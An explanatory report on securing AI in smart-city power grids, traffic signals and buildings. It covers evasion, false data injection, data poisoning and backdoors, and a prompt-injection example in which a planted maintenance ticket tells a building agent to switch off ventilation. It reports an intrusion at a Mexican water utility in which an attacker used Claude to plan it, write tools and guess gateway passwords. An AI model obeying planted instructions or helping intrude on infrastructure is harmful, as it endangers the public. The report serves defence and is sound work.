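# Securing AI in smart cities: power grids, transport and buildings

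## How AI runs city services and where it can be attacked

A smart city monitors and runs its services with networked sensors, software and automated control. These services usually include electricity, traffic signals, water, public transport and the heating and cooling of buildings. Smart-city guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies in four other countries also applies the term to university campuses and military bases. The agencies define a smart city as a community that links the equipment running its infrastructure to networks and applications that collect and analyse data, sometimes with artificial intelligence (AI).

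Engineers call that equipment operational technology (OT), meaning hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists building automation and transport systems among its examples. OT once ran on isolated networks with proprietary protocols and specialised hardware, so outsiders had few ways to get in. Operators have since adopted standard computers and network protocols so that they can reach the equipment remotely, which has removed much of that isolation. Where AI has been added, an attacker who feeds it false information can cause a physical failure without touching the equipment that fails.

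### One control loop, three services

Operational technology (OT) works in loops. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command, and an actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) carries it out. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, within milliseconds in some systems and over minutes in others. The loop can be split into five steps: sense, estimate, predict, decide and act. AI is mostly used in the steps between sensing and acting.

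A distribution grid is the local network that carries power from substations to homes. In a neighbourhood with many rooftop solar panels, the panels push power back into the grid at noon and raise the voltage, which can fall again within minutes when clouds arrive. Meters and substation instruments report voltage, current and power, but they don't cover every point and their readings contain some error. Software can therefore perform state estimation, which computes the grid's condition from many imperfect measurements. Statistical tests, known as bad-data detection, flag measurements inconsistent with the estimated state. A forecasting model uses the weather, the hour and past consumption to predict demand and solar output. An operator or a program then decides whether to shift a transformer's voltage setting, charge a battery or hold back some of the solar power, and remotely controlled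 devices carry out the decision. If the model overestimates afternoon solar output, the operator will have too little power from other sources.

A signalled intersection runs the same loop. Wire loops in the road surface, cameras or radio messages from vehicles to roadside equipment (vehicle-to-infrastructure, or V2I, messages) detect approaching traffic. Software uses these to estimate the queue on each approach, may predict how many more vehicles will arrive, and decides which phase (a set of movements that get green together) comes next and for how long. The signal controller in the roadside cabinet switches the lamps, subject to fixed rules such as a minimum green time and a clearance interval between phases. The queue estimate can be based on a very short stretch of road. In Gurugram, a city near Delhi whose new signals adjust green times from camera counts, the cameras detect vehicles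 only within 20 to 30 metres, according to Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode*.

In an office building, sensors report temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, which rises with the number of people in a room. Software estimates how warm and how full each zone is, predicts the afternoon's heat from the weather forecast, and may decide to cool the building early, before electricity gets expensive. The actuators are dampers, valves, fans and chillers. The AI can set a target temperature and leave a conventional controller to operate this equipment. NIST describes this arrangement as nested loops, in which one loop supplies the target for another. If an attacker corrupts the loop that sets the target, the equipment will carry out the wrong plan even though it is working correctly.

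### The Purdue levels

Security engineers usually describe these systems with the Purdue model, which divides industrial networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, assigns uses of AI to each level. The city examples in the table are not from the guidance.

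| Level | What sits there | City example | AI at that level, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Vehicle detector, voltage sensor, damper motor | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Signal controller in a roadside cabinet | Lightweight pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing |
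| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and systems that gather readings and send commands | Substation control screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past operating data, site management software | Control room for a group of buildings | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5: business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Work orders, planning, billing | Large language models, AI agents, analysis of exported OT data |

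The agencies list both established and potential uses of AI, so the table shows where AI fits but is not a count of what cities have installed. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data that has already left the control network.

City systems do not always keep these layers separate. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, which ties a low level directly to the outside world. Dubai plans to link every traffic signal in the emirate to one management centre early in 2027 and to let AI adjust signal timings using existing cameras, according to Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026). Such a centre can coordinate traffic across the city, but it also gives an intruder one place from which to reach every intersection.

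### What is in service and what is still research

Forecasting models have the longest record. Predictive AI still accounts for most industrial uses of AI, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), and CISA notes that equipment makers build models into their devices, for instance to predict grid frequency. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) describes Green Light, which models traffic patterns from Google Maps data and recommends changes to signal plans. By May 2025 it was live in 18 cities and covered 114 intersections in Boston. Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026 that will run to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. City engineers apply Green Light's recommendations themselves, so the system doesn't go from the decide step to the act step without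 a person.

Cities also use camera perception, and some let it control traffic lights directly. Beijing's Haidian district does this at 19 intersections, as Beijing Daily reported in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Cameras and other roadside sensors track vehicles, a large AI model analyses flow and queue lengths, and the system produces about 200 candidate timing plans within 50 seconds. It adds between 1 and 15 seconds of green at a congested approach. The newspaper reports that average speeds at 13 of the intersections rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%, but it names no comparison area, so other changes in traffic could explain part of the gain. Gurugram has had more trouble. Officials there say that all 141 cameras work, but traffic police told the Hindustan Times that they regularly switch off the automatic timers at rush hour, and a project official acknowledged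 that heavy dust can blur the cameras.

Learned traffic-signal controllers are mostly still in the laboratory. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward, such as shorter delays. The existing method, actuated control, adjusts green time as detectors register cars. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) calls actuated control the current state of practice and reports beating it in simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less average delay than actuated control at one simulated intersection, but also lists reasons why the method is not ready for deployment.

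*Sim2Signal*, a benchmark by Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), examines how much of such a gain survives outside the simulator. The researchers trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second, altered one that stood in for the real world, on ten road networks modelled on five real locations. They altered one thing at a time: what the controller senses, how its commands take effect, how traffic moves, or which goals count. Performance fell under every kind of change, and it fell most when there was a delay before a requested signal phase took effect. Among the sensing faults, a shortened detection zone hurt performance most and failed detectors hurt it least. The mild effect of failed detectors is not evidence of security, because these detectors failed at random and an attacker would pick the ones that matter.

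AI agents, the newest AI systems in city services, choose and carry out actions through software tools, usually with a language model at the centre. They typically run on the office side of a utility or city department (levels 4 and 5). Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, find that organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than they are learning to assure it. They also describe "shadow AI", the unapproved use of public chatbots for jobs such as troubleshooting equipment. An agent with a tool that writes temperature targets or switching orders acts at level 2 or below, even if it runs on the office side.

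### The attack surface along the loop

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it or take data from it. In a smart city, these points include devices on the street. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes devices that run AI close to the source of the data, often in exposed places where an intruder can tamper with the hardware, extract cryptographic keys or install altered firmware. A single city system can include many devices. Bucharest plans 305 cameras and 1,500 sensors for the first 92 intersections and pedestrian crossings of its AI signal system, according to Observator News' *Oraşul de la noi în care semafoarele vor fi controlate cu AI*.

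In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained model give a wrong output by changing its input, often without needing to open a device's casing. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, usually small enough to escape notice, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the output the attacker wants. NIST cites researchers who evaded a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs.

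False data injection means sending falsified measurements to a system that estimates or controls a physical process. Even a model that works perfectly may then produce a harmful answer. For example, a compromised meter can report normal voltage while the real voltage climbs. Bad-data detection is designed to catch falsified readings, but those that agree with one another are much harder to catch. Attackers can also target the messages between devices. In a replay attack, they record genuine readings and send them again later, so a traffic centre might receive last night's readings from an empty street during the morning rush. In spoofing, they impersonate a legitimate source. For example, they can send vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages that appear to come from vehicles that do not exist, so that the controller holds a green light for them.

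Some attacks succeed just by delaying a model's output. An attacker can jam a sensor's radio link or mount an energy-latency attack, which means submitting inputs that make the model use far more computation than usual. For example, a traffic signal controller that must decide every ten seconds cannot use a queue estimate that takes a minute.

A more patient attacker can corrupt the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning. For example, if a group of meters under-reports consumption for a season, a model retrained on their readings will forecast demand too low. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the attacker plants training examples that contain a particular pattern and the trained model behaves normally until that pattern appears in its input. A traffic camera model with a backdoor might count vehicles correctly except when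 a certain sticker is in view, when it would count none.

Attackers can also target the model itself by altering its parameters directly, which is called model poisoning. NIST associates this with suppliers who insert malicious code into a model and with federated learning, in which many devices (such as the controllers of a hundred office buildings) train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Thapa and colleagues include data sources, labelling, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers, hardware and update channels in the supply chain. An attack can enter through any of these, and one tampered update for a popular building controller would reach every building that installs it.

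Attackers can also use cloud and vendor links in ways that involve no machine learning, such as logging in with a stolen maintenance password, as they could on any other system. CISA warns that intruders who get into a city's sensor network might move into its emergency alert system if the two are connected. Attackers can also use these links to steal information about a model or its training data. In model extraction, they query a model and use its answers to learn its internals or build a copy. Other privacy attacks recover facts about the training data, which for a model trained on household electricity use could include when a family is away.

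Language models made text an attack route. Prompt injection is text planted by an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction. It can be in anything an agent reads, such as a maintenance ticket with a line telling a building agent to switch off the ventilation. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator's AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker compromises one of those sources without ever touching the control network. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

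Actuators are the final stage of the system. An attacker who can forge commands to a breaker or a chiller does not need to deceive a model, so improving the model will not stop the attack. Attackers can also alter alarm thresholds at this stage, which lets equipment run past its limits without anyone noticing.

How hard these attacks are depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker sees only its inputs or outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the most practical. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to design an attack, and try that attack on the real target. The output of a traffic-signal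 model is unusually easy to observe, since anyone on the street can time the lights.

### How this differs from office computing

A failure in operational technology (OT) can injure people, whereas an office server failure mostly leads to lost data and time. NIST therefore ranks confidentiality last for OT, after safety, availability and integrity, although it comes first in ordinary information security. Rebooting, a common fix for office computers, may be unacceptable on an OT system that has to keep running.

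The equipment is also old. OT components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and some systems have been in use for more than 20. Many run operating systems that their makers no longer support, or lack the memory for security software. Operators often have to schedule outages for updates days or weeks ahead. Messages must also arrive on time, so a defence that delays them by inspecting each one can disrupt the process it protects.

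Responsibility for a city's systems is split among many vendors. One vendor usually supports each OT system, but a city owns many such systems and buys the connections between them from other vendors. CISA cautions that administrators can lose sight of the combined risk and that unclear roles slow the response to an incident. City equipment is also harder to secure physically than a company's server room, because devices such as cameras have to hang over the road.

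Proposals for protecting these systems take three approaches. The first would contain the AI by restricting what it can reach and command, so that a deceived model does little harm. The second would harden the model so that altered inputs, poisoned data and planted instructions no longer mislead it. The third would check each action against physics, either by first trying it on a digital twin (a software model of the equipment that predicts what an action will do) or through runtime assurance, in which a trusted check or backup controller can block or replace the AI's output during operation. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Containment looks weaker if someone at the roadside can mislead a model without entering any network. The case for hardening depends on how little an attacker needs to know about a model, and on whether a language model can learn to disregard instructions hidden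 in the text it reads. A physical check needs accurate measurements, so its value depends on whether operators can detect false grid readings and whether the check has any data that the attacker does not control. Any of these defences will sometimes fail, so it also matters how much of the disruption reaches the public and whether staff can still run the service by hand.

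## The case for containing the AI

Operators who contain an AI model treat it as an untrusted component, because it may be wrong or under an attacker's influence at any moment. The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT from national cyber agencies takes this view, as does the industrial security firm Dragos. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition (OT Cyber Coalition), a US industry group, is mostly concerned with attackers who use AI but recommends many of the same barriers.

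An operator can decide which commands a model may send, even though nobody can guarantee that the model will give the right output while someone is trying to deceive it. Let *A* be the set of commands open to the AI's account, and let *L*(*a*) be the damage that command *a* would do at the worst possible moment. The most damage the AI can directly cause is then the largest *L*(*a*) for any *a* in *A*. This limit is the same for an evasion attack, poisoned training data, a planted instruction or a malicious update, so the operator doesn't have to predict which will happen. If the AI can only read data, *A* is empty and the direct damage is zero, but the AI can still mislead a person who acts on its advice, which is the weakest part of the argument.

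The limit also holds when nobody has tested the model's defences, which is usually the case. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey that Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored. Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI tools against manipulation or tampering, and only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

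Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, makes the most confident case for containment in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*. Reynolds expects companies that follow ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, to face "little risk from embedded AI". Under the standards, operators divide a plant into zones and permit only the connections they have explicitly approved, so a firewall will block an AI feature that tries to contact the internet from inside a zone. This protects against AI that leaks data or receives outside commands, but not against AI that stays inside its zone and calculates the wrong voltage setting from false readings.

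### How attackers have got in

Supporters of containment can point to a run of recent incidents in city services. None of them was an attack on an AI model.

One night in April 2025, someone stopped at about 20 intersections in Silicon Valley and replaced the recordings that tell pedestrians when to cross. People who pressed the button heard imitations of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, apparently generated with AI. The buttons accept new audio over Bluetooth so cities can add spoken cues, such as street names, for blind pedestrians. A WIRED investigation, excerpted in SoylentNews' *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem*, found that the manufacturer's public manuals gave the default password and that anyone could download the configuration app. Local reporter Adriana Hernandez used public records to show in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* that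 California's transport department had never changed the manufacturer's passwords.

Palo Alto switched off the voice feature at 12 intersections, and a city spokesperson said the signals otherwise worked normally, according to The Independent's *Hackers replaced crosswalks messages with Elon Musk's voice due to 'weak password'*. The police investigation produced no results, partly because the buttons don't record who uploads audio. In March 2026, a similar hack affected two crossings in Denver, where newly installed buttons still had their factory password, CBS News' *Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging* reported.

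In the Netherlands, the weakness is in the traffic lights themselves. Ambulances, fire engines and police cars use short-range radio to request a green light. The security researcher Alwin Peppels found a way to imitate this signal and turned a red light green remotely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024). Newer lights use a different system, but tens of thousands of older ones are vulnerable and can be fixed only by replacing them, which will take road authorities until at least 2030, according to NL Times' *Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights vulnerable to hackers*. The case supports the premise of containment, that cities will have to live with insecure devices for years. It gives less support to containment as a remedy, because a firewall in the traffic centre can't stop a radio signal sent from the kerb.

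An unknown attacker used AI in an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations. The security firm Gambit later recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos helped to analyse more than 350 of them, most of which were malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used two commercial products: Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

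The attacker, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, entered the utility's office network in January 2026. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the control systems. It identified the server as a route to critical infrastructure and tried a long list of likely passwords on its login page. All of them failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

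Dragos concludes that the AI made the attack faster but contributed no new techniques. Claude identified the industrial gateway within hours, and the attacker needed no knowledge of control systems to get that far. Containment only partly succeeded. The attacker could reach the gateway's login page from the compromised office network, and the page required only a single password, so one correct guess would have given the attacker access.

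A wider set of attacks in 2026 hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Jonathan Greig reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026) that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office systems.

These attackers used whatever was easiest, and for now that is rarely the model. If a city spends its budget making a traffic model harder to deceive but leaves the default password on the signal controller, the attacker will use the password. However, these incidents can't show how well containment works against someone who targets the model, because none of the attackers tried to. The known incidents may also be a biased sample, since people are much more likely to notice a crosswalk speaking in Elon Musk's voice than a forecast that is slightly too low.

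### The architecture

CISA and its partners ask operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job without AI. If not, the containment measures start with an inventory of what is in place.

**Inventory.** An operator can't isolate a device it doesn't know about. The agencies want a regularly updated list of hardware, software and connections, which should now include every AI component and everything that relies on one. Compiling the list is slow because active network scans, routine in offices, can knock old controllers offline. Operators therefore mostly monitor existing traffic, a method that can miss isolated parts of the network. In September 2026, two years after the deadline, the US Government Accountability Office found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met federal requirements to list their networked OT and similar devices, according to Infosecurity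 Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

AI makes the list harder to complete. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the AI deployments used in operations, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents were unsure whether theirs could, so they don't know what is in *A*. A typical deployment combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

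To segment a network, the operator divides it into zones and permits only the traffic that each zone needs. Firewalls filter traffic between zones. A jump host, a specially secured computer, is the only entrance for remote maintenance. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. These controls keep an intruder in a library's ventilation system from reaching the water pumps. CISA also advises designing each zone so that it can keep running when the rest of the network is down.

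Operators can restrict access more finely, down to single data points in a controller. An AI program's account might be allowed to read a transformer's voltage but not to change its setting. The agencies also want control systems kept separate from safety systems, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous.

Zero trust requires each user and device to prove its identity and permission, whereas traditional segmentation tends to trust whatever is already inside a zone. Designers also assume that an intruder is already in the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which four US departments and agencies co-wrote, warns against simply copying the office version. For example, a login rule must never lock out an engineer during an emergency, so the paper recommends closely monitored emergency accounts that expire.

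The agencies also prioritize digital signatures over encryption for many control messages. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. If the signature's certificate expires, the message is still readable and the process can continue, whereas expired encryption could halt the process. Many old devices can't sign or encrypt messages, but the operator can place a gateway in front of them to handle security. In their 2023 smart-city guidance, CISA and its partners accept that some OT networks have to trust their own devices by default. They advise cities to isolate these networks and apply zero trust to every outside connection.

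The agencies prefer the control network to send selected readings or summaries to the AI service, so that the AI never has standing access to the network. It is more convenient to give the service an account that logs in and collects the data it needs, but anyone who steals that account can log in too. For data going to office networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through an intermediate store that keeps audit records.

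A city may acquire AI as part of a product it bought for another reason. The agencies want contracts to require vendors to explain what the AI features do, where the model runs, which software components the product contains and whether the vendor will train on the city's data. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take an inappropriate action. The operator, not the vendor, should control when the AI features are on or off.

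City contracts often fall well short of this. When the crosswalk buttons were tampered with, Redwood City's contract with its maintenance vendor called for "reasonable diligence and best judgment" but did not mention passwords or digital security. Edward Fok, a former cybersecurity official at the US Federal Highway Administration who briefly investigated the tampering, told WIRED that cities need security clauses in such contracts, especially as AI and powerful sensors enter transport.

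The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They consider these models too unreliable because a model can invent a plausible falsehood and pass it to an operator, so the warning would apply even without an attacker. It covers only safety decisions, and a language model could still summarise maintenance records or draft a work order.

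For AI in general, the agencies advise limiting active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to signal when a person should step in. Staff should learn to check the AI's output by independent means, including looking at and listening to the equipment. The agencies also encourage operators to ask for explanations of AI outputs, although explanations can also help attackers. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other machines.

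**Fallback.** The operator decides in advance how poor the AI's results may become before conventional automation takes over, and staff need a documented way to bypass the AI. There is also a commercial reason for a fallback, given by Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026). He expects a market correction in AI at some point, and a city could lose a service overnight if its vendor fails. The smart-city guidance goes further and calls for plans and trained staff to run every critical function by hand.

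### A demand forecast, from meter to operator

The agencies illustrate their advice with a maintenance model that can read OT data but not write to it. A model that forecasts demand could work in much the same way. A utility might use one to predict the next day's 6 p.m. load on one feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood.

1. Meters and substation sensors send their readings to a database inside the control network. Each hour, a program adds them up and sends the feeder's total through a data diode to a server in a buffer zone between the control and office networks.
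2. A forecasting server on the office side picks up the totals, adds the weather forecast and runs the model, which predicts 40 megawatts (MW). The server has no account on the control network. It records the time, the inputs and the result.
3. A second program compares the result with a simple forecast based on recent days with similar weather. If the gap between the two forecasts has averaged zero in the past, with a standard deviation of 2 MW, a common rule would raise an alarm at three standard deviations, or 6 MW.
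4. The operator reads the forecast on an office-network screen in the control room, since the diode lets nothing back in. The agencies would ideally have AI monitoring appear on the operators' existing displays. That would require a second, inbound path, for example a gateway that accepts one number an hour in a fixed format and rejects everything else.
5. The operator compares the forecast with the current load and decides how much battery power to reserve. The command goes through the ordinary control system, under the operator's name and subject to the usual equipment limits. If the forecast is missing, or has recently been too inaccurate, the operator uses the simple one.

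Suppose an attacker takes over the forecasting server. The attacker can read the feeder's load history but can't open a breaker or discharge a battery. If the AI's forecast and the simple forecast are both 40 MW, changing the AI's forecast to 10 MW will set off the alarm. Changing it to 35 MW will not, and an operator who trusts that figure will plan for 5 MW too little. On most days the utility could buy the difference at a higher price, but on a very hot evening the line might overload.

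An attacker who falsifies the meter readings could do more harm with less access. The false totals would pass through the diode like any others and shift both forecasts in the same direction, so the comparison in step 3 might show nothing unusual.

### Ways around the barriers

Network diagrams show planned connections, but contractors add others when they plug in a laptop, bring an update on a USB drive or log in from home to repair a pump. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as a way in, up from 15% a year earlier, and 30% named the supply chain, up from 21%. CISA's zero-trust guide calls remote access "a major weakness" and says segmentation alone is not foolproof, since people misconfigure networks and write access rules that are too permissive. Human approval can also fail, because site staff often approve an after-hours access request once they recognise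 the caller's voice, and one respondent in five had come across deepfakes aimed at site personnel.

The agencies reply that operators can restrict these routes even if they can't close them. They can give a contractor access for a single maintenance window, through a jump host that requires a second proof of identity and records the session. Staff can check removable media before use. Zero trust is based on the assumption that some intruders will get through, so operators also have to monitor traffic inside each zone.

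Dragos emphasises monitoring and expects prevention alone to become less effective as attackers' AI improves. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and organisations that invest in it probably have better security in other ways too, so the gap overstates what monitoring alone achieves.

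John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, considers the advice sound but says many operators can't follow it. In a comment published by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, Strand argues that some old systems are too hard to replace and some can't even be isolated without disrupting the service they support. Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens told Infosecurity Magazine that because operators often can't patch old equipment quickly, they need segmentation to limit how far an intruder can get from a compromised controller. Segmentation works when a device can't be patched but its connections can be restricted. If neither is possible, as with some of the systems Strand describes, the city is left with monitoring and eventual replacement.

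Strict containment also gives up some of what cities want from AI. An operator has hours to review tomorrow's demand forecast, but nobody can approve every green light in Haidian, where the AI adjusts signals by a few seconds at a time. If staff had to confirm each change, they would soon do so without looking. The agencies advise limiting AI control without a human but do not rule it out. Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends placing checks between the AI and the controller. These would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal operating range and send safety-related changes to a person. In the earlier notation, the AI gets a small *A* with no very damaging commands in it. The remaining risk is that permitted commands do harm in combination, for example by adding a few seconds of green to the wrong approach in every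 rush-hour cycle.

Containment has the most difficulty with false reports that arrive through a legitimate channel. Dutch researchers found this weakness in smart traffic lights that turn green for approaching cyclists. Wesley Neelen of the security company Zolder could pose as a cyclist from a distance and get a green light because the system did not check who was sending the report, according to NL Times' *Smart traffic lights can be manipulated*. Segmentation would not have helped, because the system was built to accept reports from cyclists and a firewall would have let this one through.

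Zero trust solves part of the problem, because a system that verified each sender would have rejected an invented cyclist. It would still accept a false location from a genuine phone, or a false detection from a genuine camera with a misleading sticker in its view. In those cases containment can only limit the consequences. The controller in the roadside cabinet still enforces its minimum green and clearance times, so a false report can waste green time but can't give crossing traffic a green at the same time. The delay also stays at one intersection, unless a central system uses the same false count to retime the signals around it.

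## The case for hardening the model

Even a well-contained model needs inputs that outsiders can influence, such as camera images and weather data, so a firewall can't simply block them. Supporters of hardening therefore try to change the model so that false inputs affect its output less.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how an attack on a load forecast can disrupt recovery from a blackout. Operators reconnect a local grid in stages and use the forecast to plan how much demand to take on. If an attacker has altered the external data behind the forecast, operators may plan to reconnect more load than the grid can carry, and the restoration fails. Utilities also increasingly run forecasting models on cloud platforms, where an attacker can learn how a model behaves by sending it queries, without breaking into the utility's network.

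Small changes to a model's input can cause large errors in its forecasts. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) tested a neural network that forecasts wind power for all of Germany from maps of predicted wind speed. Altering the wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second raised the model's typical error from 5.24% of installed capacity to 46.18%. A change that small should alter a common turbine's output by no more than 10% of its rated power, according to the turbine's power curve. Most of the extra error therefore came from the model being too sensitive to its input, which better training might correct.

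### Adversarial training

The main method is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model while it is learning and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Let *f*(*x*; *θ*) be the forecast for input *x* from a model with parameters *θ*, let *y* be the true value, and let *δ* be the attacker's change to the input, which can be no larger than *ε*. Developers then look for the parameters that

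minimise over *θ* the average of max { loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) : ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* }

The part in braces represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that makes the forecast worst. The developer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case error small on average over the training examples.

A simple forecaster might predict a feeder's 6 p.m. load from its noon reading *x*, using the formula *a* + *bx* with *a* = 9.6 and *b* = 0.8. If the noon reading is 38 megawatts (MW), the forecast is 40 MW. If the true evening load is 41 MW, the squared error is 1. An attacker who can change the reading by up to 2 MW does the most damage by lowering it to 36, because the forecast is already too low. The forecast then drops to 38.4 MW and the squared error rises to 2.6², or 6.76. The training program keeps 41 as the right answer and adjusts *a* and *b* slightly so that a reading of 36 gives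 a forecast closer to 41. It then moves on to another day, when the forecast may be too high and the worst change is to raise the reading.

In this model the worst squared error is always (|*e*| + *ε*|*b*|)², where *e* is the error on the true reading. Training therefore favours a smaller *b*, so the forecast relies less on the noon reading. With *b* = 0.5, a false change of 2 MW moves the forecast by 1 MW, compared with 1.6 MW before. But a smaller *b* can also make the forecast less accurate. If a heatwave really raises the noon load by 10 MW, the forecast rises by only 5 MW, compared with 8 MW in the original model.

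For a neural network, no simple formula gives the worst change, so the program has to search for it. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attack electricity-price forecasts with a common search of this kind. It takes ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the error, and cuts back any change that exceeds *ε*. They point out that the search moves towards the worst case but may not reach it. A model hardened this way has been trained only against the attacks that the search found.

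### What the training gains and costs

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, first trained a forecaster on clean data, then repeatedly attacked batches of that data and retrained the forecaster on the altered inputs with the correct answers. They limited the attacker differently, allowing changes of any size that didn't set off an alarm. The table gives their results on two public datasets alongside those for German wind power. Each cell shows the error on normal data, then the error under attack.

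| Forecast | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power, all of Germany (% of capacity) | 5.24 → 46.18 | 6.22 → 7.77 | *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* |
| Wind power, single farms (% of capacity) | 12.90 → 15.30 | 13.24 → 14.99 | *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* |
| Road traffic, San Francisco (dataset's units) | 0.0121 → 0.0692 | 0.0127 → 0.0655 | Anand and Pappas |
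| River flow (dataset's units) | 10.62 → 12.06 | 7.35 → 10.10 | Anand and Pappas |

The national wind model gained by far the most from retraining, becoming nearly immune to the attack while losing about one percentage point of accuracy. The single-farm model, which had a different design, was fairly robust to begin with, so choosing a less fragile model can achieve much of what retraining does. Retraining was a poor trade-off for the San Francisco traffic model, whose error rose by about 6% in normal conditions and fell by about 5% under attack. The river model improved both in normal conditions and under attack.

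Anand and Pappas also forecast the hourly electricity use of a single large consumer. After adversarial training, the average error on clean data fell slightly, from 48.18 to 46.36 kilowatts, which they attribute to less overfitting. Under attack, the error was still 224.86 kilowatts, almost five times as high. They do not report the original model's error under attack on this dataset, so it is unclear how much the training helped against attacks.

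The best recent result is for a controller trained to operate batteries, solar inverters and transformer settings on a simulated local grid with 123 connection points, described in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026). An attacker could falsify the voltages that the controller received. Over 50 simulated days, the ordinary controller allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack and 5,437 with one. After adversarial training, the controller allowed none under the same attack and scored slightly better on clean data too. A controller trained against a cruder, one-step attack allowed 257 violations under the stronger one. Chung and Zhang used the same limit on the attacker's changes in training and testing, so their result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker exceeded it.

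Adversarial training usually prepares a model only for small changes to its input, and this limit is a weakness of the method. Researchers took it from image recognition, where an attacker wants changes too small to see, but someone who controls a road sensor can report any believable speed. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, designed false readings that look like an ordinary traffic jam and tested them on five forecasting models with three datasets each. Adversarial training against the usual small changes gave little protection. In five of the 15 combinations, the error on the targeted road was higher than with no defence (in one case 145.0 vehicles per five minutes, against 137.2). The training helped in some others, and in one it cut the error from 36.9 to 13.6.

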